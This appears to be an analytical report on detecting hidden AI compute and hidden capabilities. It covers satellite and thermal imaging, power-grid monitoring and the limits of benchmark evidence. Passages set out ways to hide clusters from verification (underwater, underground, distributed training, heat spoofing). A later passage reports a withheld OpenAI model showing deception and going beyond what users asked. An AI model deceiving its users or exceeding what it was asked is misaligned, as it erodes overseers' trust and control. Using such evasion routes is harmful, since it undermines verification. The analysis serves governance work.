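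Chinese data centres are as visible from space as American ones, but fewer public documents describe them. The timeline for an American site, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, rests partly on regulatory filings. The timeline for Bayin Ulanqab rests on images, estimates of cooling and assumptions about chips, and Epoch AI says only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The largest tenant files no American annual report, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. The paper's own estimate, based on mapping more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW for data centres of all kinds.

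None of this requires deliberate secrecy. Officials held a ceremony when work began at Horinger, and a local government announced the completion of one of the buildings there. Chinese officials often want credit for such projects. Military sites would be different, and the search that found Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab does not indicate how many of them exist.

### Can photographs measure computing power?

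In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the distribution of computing power, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking it. An image doesn't show the number or type of chips in a building, or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still independently confirm construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

The evidence from Horinger partly supports both sides. Cottier and Bye put the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Their estimate also depends on sales figures and on assumptions about which Huawei chips are inside, which photographs can't show. Heim and Pilz were right to doubt that images could count chips. But even the top of the range is only about an eighth of the estimate for Colossus 2, the American site that is the world's largest AI data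 centre by computing power. The estimates are therefore precise enough to show that Huawei's site does not rival it.

### How the visible signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how visible a smaller data centre would be. They compare its likely cooling equipment with what American commercial buildings normally have.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Likely cooling | How ordinary it looks |
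|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | An array of cooling towers, or large water-cooled chillers | 3% of buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space, have central chillers |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of buildings have packaged air conditioning |

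Going by these percentages, a cooling tower on a small building is about as rare as a central chiller. Telling a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents from one with 1,000 therefore depends more on the size of the cooling equipment than on its type. A 10 MW site might occupy only 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, yet have a row of cooling towers tall enough for a far larger building. A 1 MW site needs the kind of chillers found at a hospital, hotel or supermarket.

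The choice of chips also affects how large a site must be. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has about 11,800 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW of IT power, while Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips, has about 4,800. Anyone hiding a data centre that used Huawei's chips would therefore have to conceal about two and a half times as much power and cooling to get the same computing power.

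The best test of detection from space used a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to identify data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it detected every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

That supports a threshold near 10 MW, but not very firmly, because a classifier can catch every large site in a small sample and still miss a fair number elsewhere. If the sample had contained 20 large sites, a classifier that misses 14% of such sites would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this one analysis.

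A real search also produces false alarms, which the share of data centres caught does not measure. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are secret data centres, and a classifier catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Analysts would have about 505 buildings to check. Sharp new images at $1,000 per building would cost about half a million dollars, which a government or a well-funded institute could afford. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be about 5,000 buildings to check, and the images would cost about $5 million.

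None of these figures accounts for deliberate hiding. When Koopmanschap and Barten account for it, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They say that what is possible under active concealment is very uncertain, so the range is a judgement.

### Underwater, underground or in an old building

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Seawater makes cooling easy, and submarine power cables already carry far more than the 150 to 200 MW required. But the project would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each. Microsoft's full-scale experiment off Orkney, which ended in 2020, used 0.24 MW. A Chinese facility off Shanghai, only partly under water, was running at 2.3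 MW in May 2026.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a large data centre underwater. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Only some interruptions need a technician, but faulty network connections often do, and with current designs the operator has to raise a whole capsule to reach one. A state could instead install large numbers of spare parts and connections, but this would cost more and take longer.

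An underwater site would also be easiest to detect during installation. Probably only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and a similar number of shipyards could make the capsules. Satellites can monitor both. Once the site was running, its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface, and a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to hear it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a data centre would be much harder to hide at sea than on land.

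One alternative is to build underground, in a mine or a new cavern, where technicians could reach the machines normally. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering, but they do not estimate the cost. As a rough calculation, if 10,000 H100-equivalents fit into 2,000 square metres, 100,000 would need 20,000 square metres. Digging a cavern of that area with a five-metre ceiling would mean removing 100,000 cubic metres of rock, or 10,000 lorry loads of ten cubic metres each. An old mine would avoid most of that work and the months it takes, though its tunnels might not be wide or dry enough. Both a mine and a new cavern would still have to release the machines' heat outside.

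Putting the chips in an ordinary industrial building is easier still. The lorries and commuting staff look normal, and if the building already exists, satellite images will show no recent clearing, foundations or steel frame. Reuse can also save time, so secrecy may not slow the project. New cooling equipment, generators and a substation would still be visible, unless the building already had such equipment or the owner put it indoors. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

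### Who can get the pictures

Outside analysts rely on satellites they don't control. They can find old images much more easily than current ones, and cloud can hide a rainy region for weeks. The Federation of American Scientists says analysts need a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer to identify a data centre's main features, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimetres for counting fans. Governments can also restrict image sales. American law has limited the sharpness of the images of Israel that American companies may sell since the 1990s, and the limit has been 40 centimetres since 2020. Anyone who wanted similar protection for a data centre would also need the cooperation of European suppliers, since Airbus sells images of comparable quality.

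Even governments with the best satellites can miss activity at a site they already know. In 1995 American satellites detected preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. American diplomats confronted India with the evidence and India held off, but the confrontation also taught Indian officials what American analysts looked for. On May 11, 1998, India exploded three nuclear devices there, and American intelligence had given no warning. The engineers had done much of the work at night and made the site look normal. A review led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah also blamed American analysts' assumption that India's new government would not act on its open support for nuclear weapons.

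The engineers at Pokhran could tidy up before morning because their site was small and the job was short, but builders can't take down the steel frame of a data hall before the next satellite passes. A closer parallel to Pokhran is fitting out a building that already has power and cooling, where the only work left is to carry the chips inside.

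## Does electricity use reveal hidden computing?

Chips secretly installed in an old factory still need power. They move nothing and store almost no energy, so nearly all the power they draw becomes heat.

That heat has to leave the building quickly. A 10 MW site might occupy a 2,000-square-metre hall with a five-metre ceiling, which holds about 12 tonnes of air. If the cooling failed and all the heat went into the air, the air would warm by almost 1°C a second. The walls and machines would absorb some of the heat, but nobody can run a large cluster for long without cooling. The electricity entering a site and the heat leaving it are therefore nearly equal, so an analyst who can't read the meter can try to estimate the heat instead.

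### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI starts from the cooling equipment outside a data centre. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, its researchers found that a unit's capacity depends closely on features that satellites can see, such as the number and width of its fans. An analyst identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and calculates the power available to the computers:

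$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI normally estimates a site's total power by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, which tend to cool more efficiently, and by 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. In the model, their total cooling capacity is 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW at the industry's standard ratios.

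Few estimates are that close. Where Epoch AI had only a rougher figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, its predictions ranged from 77% to 118% of that figure. It had tuned the model on these comparisons, so they are not an independent test. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW. The mistake was noticeable because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but an estimate 50% too high might have looked plausible.

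Other evidence helps to catch such errors. Epoch AI has six estimates of total power for each building at Abilene, some based on reported capacity and others on cooling or chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. A secret site would have no reported capacity or public permit, so an analyst would have to rely on estimates from the cooling equipment, which have a wide margin of error.

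### Colossus

Epoch AI's calculations put the total power of xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis at roughly 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The published figure is 300 MW. With an overhead factor of 1.4 and the 1,454 watts that Epoch AI allows for each H100 and its share of the other equipment, 200 MW would run about 98,000 chips and 500 MW about 246,000. That is enough to show that Colossus is among the world's largest clusters. Colossus reportedly has 200,000 chips, but the estimate couldn't show whether xAI had overstated that count by half, because the true number would then be about 133,000, which is also within the range.

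The substations allowed a better estimate. The local utility had published the capacity of one as 150 MW, and satellite images showed another of about the same size. Using that figure, an analyst could infer that the second substation would add another 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had requested that additional amount, for a total of 300 MW.

Gas turbines also supplied power, and photographs from the April 2025 flight show 35 of them. Accounts differ on whether xAI had permits for even 15. The Federation says it did, while DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* says the company had only applied for permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which commissioned the flight, says xAI had installed all 35 without any permits. Local officials had claimed that only 15 were running.

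### What thermal imaging adds

An ordinary photograph doesn't show whether a turbine is running. The flight over Colossus also took thermal images, and DeSmog reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat. The law centre was campaigning against the turbines and wanted a high number, but anyone can count the hot exhausts in its pictures.

Journalists later used the same technique across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had installed turbines to power Colossus 2. *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that the environmental newsroom Floodlight filmed them with a thermal drone in late January 2026. Fences and trees hid most of the plant from the ground, so the reporter flew the drone from the back garden of a resident across the street, Gillies recounts in *Inside the reporting*. Emails between xAI's consultants and state regulators confirmed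 that the site had 27 turbines without permits. Floodlight showed the images to three experts, including a former head of air enforcement at the Environmental Protection Agency, and then reported that at least 15 turbines were running.

The US Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* puts the combined capacity of the 27 turbines at nearly 500 MW. If they were all the same size, 15 at full output would supply about 275 MW. The drone made it possible to roughly estimate the power in use, which couldn't be done by counting the turbines alone.

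Turbines are easy to spot in thermal images because their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air. The air leaving a data centre's cooling units is only somewhat warmer than its surroundings, and satellite images show it much less clearly than drone images do. Teague and colleagues note that thermal images from Landsat 8, a public American satellite, have a resolution of 100 metres. Each pixel covers 10,000 square metres, five times the area of the 10 MW hall. If the hall's roof were 10°C warmer than the ground around it, the pixel's average temperature would be only about 2°C higher than the ground's.

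The British company SatVu says its HotSat-2 satellite can distinguish details of 3.5 metres by day and night. That would be a great improvement, but the satellite does not seem to have been independently tested on finding unknown data centres. The independent results from Memphis and Southaven come from aircraft that were free to fly close to known sites. These results support using thermal images to check whether a site is running, as Epoch AI also does, more than they support using the images to search a country.

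### Dividing one large load into many small ones

All these methods work best when the computing is in one place. Developers normally prefer that, because the chips in a training run have to exchange updates after every batch of data, often about once a second.

Distributed training spreads the training of one model across several sites that exchange updates. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own full copy of the model for many steps before sharing the changes. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes later versions that need even less communication, and argues that nobody could detect sufficiently small sites by their heat or electricity use.

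If that is right, one of the best signs of a large training run could disappear. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the possibility that this will happen within a decade, but acknowledges doubts about whether distributed training can keep up with the best conventional methods.

Distributed training does not reduce the total heat. A cluster that draws 32 MW in one building would draw at least as much across 1,200 buildings, but each building would use only about 26 kilowatts (kW). Whether the project is easier to find depends on how unusual a steady 26 kW draw is.

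### A national search for 26 kilowatts

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) tests Rahman's claim against data on American electricity use. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that one proposed treaty would let anyone run without registering them. In practice, an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW. Parshall adds 60% to the resulting 16 kW for cooling, which brings the site to about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so the site uses about as much electricity as 20 homes.

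An AI training site uses power day and night. Utilities measure how steady a customer's demand is by its load factor, the average load divided by the peak. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains continuously has one close to 1. An owner who ran the chips only during office hours would look more normal but would lose at least half of the computing.

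A house is therefore a poor place to hide computing. The site would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that serves a group of homes, and would probably need a second air conditioner running all year.

A commercial building with its own meter is only slightly less conspicuous. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, but very few draw power steadily. Parshall looked at 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW and found only six with a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

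If the sample's rate of six in 796 applied to all 943,000 buildings nationally, about 7,100 buildings with no AI computing would look like a small AI site. The true number could be higher, because the sample consists mostly of university and public buildings and may underrepresent places such as cold stores. But 7,100 visits would be less than a quarter of the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, carries out each year.

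### Behind somebody else's meter

A site that shares a meter with a larger user doesn't stand out in this way. Parshall assumes a utility would notice an increase of more than a fifth in the host's average load, so a 16-chip site would need a host that uses at least 128 kW. About 235,000 American sites are large enough. The meter can't show which of them have chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random.

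They would not have to visit all of them, because they need to find only one part of the project to expose it. If $S$ of $N$ possible hosts are guilty and inspectors visit $k$ of them at random, the chance that every guilty host escapes is approximately

$$P(\text{all escape}) = \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{S}$$

A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would need about 130 of the small sites to finish within two years. With 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would need to make about 5,300 visits in that time, or 2,650 a year, to cut the chance of missing every site to 5%. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would need only 13 sites, so reaching the same 5% would take about 24,000 visits a year.

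These numbers generously assume that every visit to a guilty host succeeds. If half fail, the number of visits doubles. They also assume that inspectors know how large the hidden sites are. If they don't, the figure for $10^{26}$ FLOP rises to about 6,700 a year, and for $10^{25}$ FLOP to about 40,000. The rule that a host must use five times as much power as the hidden site is a judgement about what a utility would notice, which Parshall did not test on real hosts. But the calculation leaves out informers. Each of 130 hosts would have electricians, technicians and other staff who might ask about the new machines.

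There are far fewer places to hide a larger cluster. Parshall estimates that one cluster would need almost 20,000 H100s to complete $10^{27}$ FLOP in about two years, and would draw 32 MW. That is well above the 10 MW or so at which data centres become recognisable from space. For the cluster to be only about a fifth of its host's load, the host would have to average around 150 MW. The United States has about fifty such industrial sites, including steel mills, refineries and chemical works, all in heavily documented industries.

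The two-year limit assumes a treaty that has slowed AI progress. Without one, later runs with better chips and methods would overtake a run that took two years, and the same reasoning gives a limit of about four and a half months. Finishing the run in that time would take more than 100,000 H100s and about 170 MW.

More efficient chips make hidden computing harder to detect from electricity use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster two years from now could match the computing of the 32 MW cluster on about 12.5 MW, even if AI still needed as much computing as it does today.

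### The rhythm of training

An inspector might be able to tell whether a known data centre is training a model or running one for users by measuring its power more than once a second. In conventional training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange updates. Power falls by about 30% during the pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. In ordinary use, chips answer requests as they arrive, so their power use has no such shared rhythm.

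Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated both kinds of work and built a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases without training. Treating every five minutes as a separate test would still produce about three false alarms a day at each data centre, so they also combine the evidence over many hours.

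The data are synthetic, because companies do not publish power readings of this kind. The detector also responds to any load with a similar cycle, which can come from processing a large batch of requests together or from equipment unrelated to AI.

The rhythm is harder to detect from further up the grid. Parshall added recorded and simulated AI loads to measurements from two Californian research campuses and could often pick them out. But the United States has about 200,000 feeders, the lines that carry power from local substations towards customers. If monitoring each feeder raised one false alarm a day, inspectors would face six million a month. Steady consumption is therefore the more practical sign for a national search.

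### How utilities catch thieves

Power companies already look for hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, an average of 97 MW. Using figures from police raids, Parshall estimates that the lights at each site drew 20 to 32 kW, which suggests several thousand sites. Fans and cooling could have doubled or tripled the load, so the growers may have been easier to find than a 16-chip site. (By Parshall's own account, AI wrote the appendix with this calculation, but it names its sources.)

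The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and compared the energy entering each part of its network with the total billed to customers there. Any difference beyond normal losses suggested theft. By December 2015 the utility had more than 9,000 measuring points on the network, and it reports that theft fell by more than 80%. The comparison can't have caused much of the early part of that fall, because theft had been declining since 2012 and the comparison started only in about 2015.

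This method finds electricity that nobody has paid for. A covert cluster with an ordinary account would add equally to the electricity supplied and the electricity billed, so comparing the two would not reveal it. A closer parallel is Sacramento's municipal utility, which gave police lists of customers with unusually high consumption. According to filings in a lawsuit against the utility, the threshold eventually fell to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip site uses about 26 kW, roughly seven times as much. But the police were looking for houses, where 3.8 kW is unusual, and many businesses use 26 kW.

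China's ban on cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a search for hidden computers. In June 2021 Sichuan province ordered 26 mining projects to close, and that August hardly any of the world's Bitcoin mining appeared to be in China. In September, China's share was 22.3% in the University of Cambridge's data, which the university's researchers took as a sign of extensive underground mining. Either the authorities could not find the miners or some officials did not want to. Jiangsu province did track down more than 4,500 internet addresses used for mining, but it did so through their network traffic, not their electricity use.

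### When the state owns the meters

Most of these searches relied on utilities' data, which private analysts don't have and even a government faces legal limits on collecting. Parshall considers only the domestic case, in which inspectors can trust the meters. A state with a secret project could withhold the readings, alter them or tell the utility not to ask questions. The study is good evidence that a government could find a private project in its own country, but it provides little evidence about whether outsiders could find a government's project.

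Parshall also leaves out power generated off the grid. A developer can add this quickly, as xAI did at Southaven by bringing in turbines on lorry trailers and running them without unloading them. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce more than the roughly 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need. A site with its own power supply would not appear in a utility's records. But gas turbines are hot and loud and need constant fuel, and the ones at Southaven attracted far more attention than a grid connection would have.

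Outsiders looking for a state's project must rely mainly on images, equipment orders and published statistics. Cooling units, substations and power lines are visible in images regardless of who owns the electricity meter. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the public statements and private records of the companies that supply them. A foreign manufacturer of transformers or chillers keeps accounts that the buyer's government can't edit. However, only the manufacturer's public statements are open-source, and factories and hospitals buy similar equipment.

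Regional electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal any but the largest sites. In British Columbia, for example, BC Hydro sold about 53,000 GWh to domestic customers in the year to March 2014, an average of roughly 6,050 MW.

| Load | Average power | Share of BC Hydro's sales |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-chip site | 26 kW | 0.0004% |
| A cluster of 20,000 H100s | 32 MW | 0.5% |
| Cannabis growers' theft at its peak | 97 MW | 1.6% |
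| Colossus at its published capacity | 300 MW | 5% |
| A 1 GW site | 1,000 MW | 17% |

A cold winter or a new paper mill could easily change a province's consumption by more than 0.5%. A 1 GW site would be hard to miss in accurate figures, but satellites would already have found it. The state also compiles the statistics and could leave out a site it wanted to hide.

### Other users and deliberate fakes

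Many businesses use large amounts of power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten list aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants, along with large hospitals and universities. Cryptocurrency mines are the easiest to mistake for AI data centres, because they are also buildings full of computers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,300 MW. A steady load of 10 MW is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but weak evidence of AI.

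Someone who wanted to look stronger could exploit this confusion by wasting electricity. Running heaters at 32 MW for a year would use 280 GWh and cost about $22 million at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. The 20,000 H100s in a real cluster would cost $500 million at the price Epoch AI used for the alleged diversion case. Either site would also need a building, power supply and cooling, which would cost about $240 million by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. Imitating the cluster's heat for its first year would therefore cost roughly a third as much as a working cluster.

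From above, the site could look convincing, with fans turning and vapour rising from real cooling towers. A meter that takes rapid readings would show that the load lacked the power pattern of AI training, but the bluffer could refuse to install one. The bluffer could also earn back some of the electricity bill by running dedicated cryptocurrency mining machines in the hall, which can't train an AI model but give off as much heat per watt as machines that can.

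## What does a released model prove?

Outsiders who test a released model may see it write a working program or solve a new mathematics problem. A hall full of cryptocurrency machines can imitate the heat of an AI data centre, but it can't do either of these things. The test sets a lower bound on the developer's capability but doesn't show what more the developer can do.

Suppose a released model solves 70% of a set of difficult problems that its developer has never seen. A developer without that level of capability could hardly have produced this result, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the developer having it is very high. But the model would score 70% whether or not the developer had a much better one in reserve, so the likelihood ratio for a hidden model is close to 1, and the score is almost no evidence either way.

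### Who runs the model?

The strength of a lower bound depends on how much of the test outsiders control. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, defines open models as those whose developers release the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model, retrain it and keep it. Users can reach a closed model only through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send questions and receive answers.

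| Form of release | Who picks the questions? | Who runs the model? | What do outsiders keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Outsiders | Outsiders | The model itself |
| Access through an interface | Outsiders | The developer | The answers |
| Demonstration | Usually the developer | The developer | A recording |
| Announced score | The developer | The developer | A number |

Outsiders using an interface can't see which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined ways to identify the model from its text alone. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that told different companies' models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. But when Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish models from their compressed copies, the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model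 its name doesn't help much, because the provider can instruct it to give another. A provider can also use a substitute for only some requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes this kind of substitution as invisible in any single response.

Most of this research is about providers who save money by serving a cheaper model than they advertise. Someone bluffing about capability would instead pass questions to a better model. That should be easier to spot, since the better model usually belongs to another company and has a different style.

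Researchers who test models through resellers can also badly underestimate a developer's capabilities. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, mostly to people in places the developers don't serve. Of the 24 model connections it tested, 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own interface, but only about 37% through the resellers.

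A developer can also prove a capability without giving anyone the model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. A proof like this is very hard to find and much easier to check, so it is good evidence however secretive the developer is. It doesn't show how many attempts the model needed, how much people helped, or whether the model is equally good at anything else.

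### How scores go up without the model getting better

An announced score can mislead even when the developer reports it accurately. The usual reason is contamination, meaning the training data included the test questions. This is often accidental, because developers train on web text and people post test questions online. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 1,000-question test unaided but has memorised the answers to 200 of the questions. It will get those 200 right, along with 60% of the other 800, and score 68%.

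Honest developers also push benchmark scores up. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training methods, developers use these scores to choose their data, settings and the version they ship. After enough of these choices, the model may do better on the tests than on other tasks. Testing with new questions solves most of this problem. It works best with downloaded weights, because weights that haven't changed since June can't have been trained on a question written in July.

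Rankings based on users' votes have no answers to memorise, but developers can tune a model to please voters. On the website LMArena, people compare anonymous answers from two models. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. The version that anyone could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

A developer can also raise its score by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a ranking's ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a developer privately tests 20 equally good versions. The highest-scoring version will on average be rated about 19 points above its true level.

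### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the small New York start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B, which he called "the world's top open-source model". It was supposedly a retrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. VentureBeat (2024) reports that by September 7 the testing company Artificial Analysis had run the downloadable version on a common test of general knowledge, where it scored the same as Meta's older Llama 3 and significantly worse than Llama 3.1.

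Shumer said something had gone wrong when HyperWrite uploaded the weights, and offered some testers a private interface. Artificial Analysis got better results through the interface, but they were still below the original claims, and it said it couldn't verify which model it was testing. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights, which again did much worse than the private interface, according to The Decoder (2024). Users also found signs that the interface was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model appeared to split text into units differently from a Llama model, and it sometimes left out the word "Claude".

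Shumer apologised on September 10. About three weeks later, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data and run the interface, published a post-mortem. He blamed a bug in the testing code for some of the inflated scores. Correcting it lowered the result on a mathematics test from 79.7% to 70.8% and slightly raised a few other scores, VentureBeat reported. Chaudhary denied using Claude and said that some of the odd behaviour also appeared in the model he had now released. Sceptics replied that he'd had a month to train a model to behave that way.

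The original scores were therefore wrong, and by Chaudhary's own account some were inflated. The claim that the service relied on Claude is plausible but unproven. Outsiders could run the released weights themselves, so they needed only a couple of days to show that the weights did not perform as claimed. They could never establish which model had been running behind the interface, because Chaudhary controlled it.

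### Ability borrowed from another model

The training data that Chaudhary released raised a separate doubt. A Reddit user found that it often contained the phrase "as an AI language model", which suggests that ChatGPT had written much of it. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Developers openly do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to train smaller ones with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

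Distillation can be cheap. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) total two billion tokens. Luong gives the average price of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in early 2026 as $4.81 per million tokens, so the answers would cost about $10,000. Output tokens cost more than the average, but even at five times that price the answers would cost about $50,000. The developer still has to pay for training and needs a decent model to start from.

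The owner of a distilled model can use everything it can do, so the model counts fully as evidence of what a state could do with AI today. It is much weaker evidence of the developer's own research ability, because another company may have made the discoveries. It is also little evidence of how well the developer would keep up if it lost access to the stronger model it distilled from.

Analysts can look for achievements that copying can't explain. Luong credits Chinese laboratories with advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry, and nobody could have learned those from another model's answers. Copying also can't explain a result that a developer reaches before anyone else, because the developer had no stronger model to copy.

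### How far ahead are the hidden models?

By late 2026 the leading American companies had better models than they sold. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Most of the sources were anonymous, and people who want a slowdown have some reason to stress how powerful the models are.

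The companies' own charts also support this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a history of the company's pretraining loss in November, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the developer teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, on a combined measure of capability. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

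Outsiders can't check these announced scores, and Anthropic, now a listed company, has reason to look strong. The mathematical proofs are better evidence that the hidden models are good, though they don't measure the gap.

The delay between having a model and releasing it is sometimes easier to measure.

| Model | Evidence that it existed | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Training finished in August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
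| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | Outside testers had it for 10 business days before deployment | About September 1, 2026 | At least 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests finished by September 28, 2026 | Cancelled | No release |
| Anthropic's August internal model | Dated August 2026 on the company's chart | None by December 4, 2026 | More than 3 months |

The figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. It is a minimum because Anthropic must have had the model before METR did. The August model may have been an experiment that Anthropic never meant to sell. There are too few cases, and the delays vary too much, for an analyst to add a standard number of months to whatever is public.

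GPT-6.1 Astra shows how quickly a public model can fall behind its developer's unreleased work. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra that same September, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the successor was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the decision. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked.

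A developer with no such model could also easily claim to have one that was too dangerous to release. OpenAI's account is more believable than a bare claim because the company had planned an October launch and admitted to embarrassing faults.

Delays aren't always the developer's choice. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June 2026 because the US government had asked it to.

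### Releasing something weaker

A developer can also sell one model while keeping a better one for a few customers. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public, having already given selected organisations the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's capability index, the company's best models had been improving by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was one point above that trend, or less than a month ahead, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Someone who tested only the public model would have seen progress close to the trend.

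Safety measures can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5 refused some questions that its filters flagged as risky, and testers could send those to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Suppose Fable would have solved 80% of those tasks and Opus solved 60%. Using Opus would lower the total score by 1.6 points, and counting every refusal as a failure would lower it by 6.4. Both methods make the developer look weaker than it is, though neither is deceptive.

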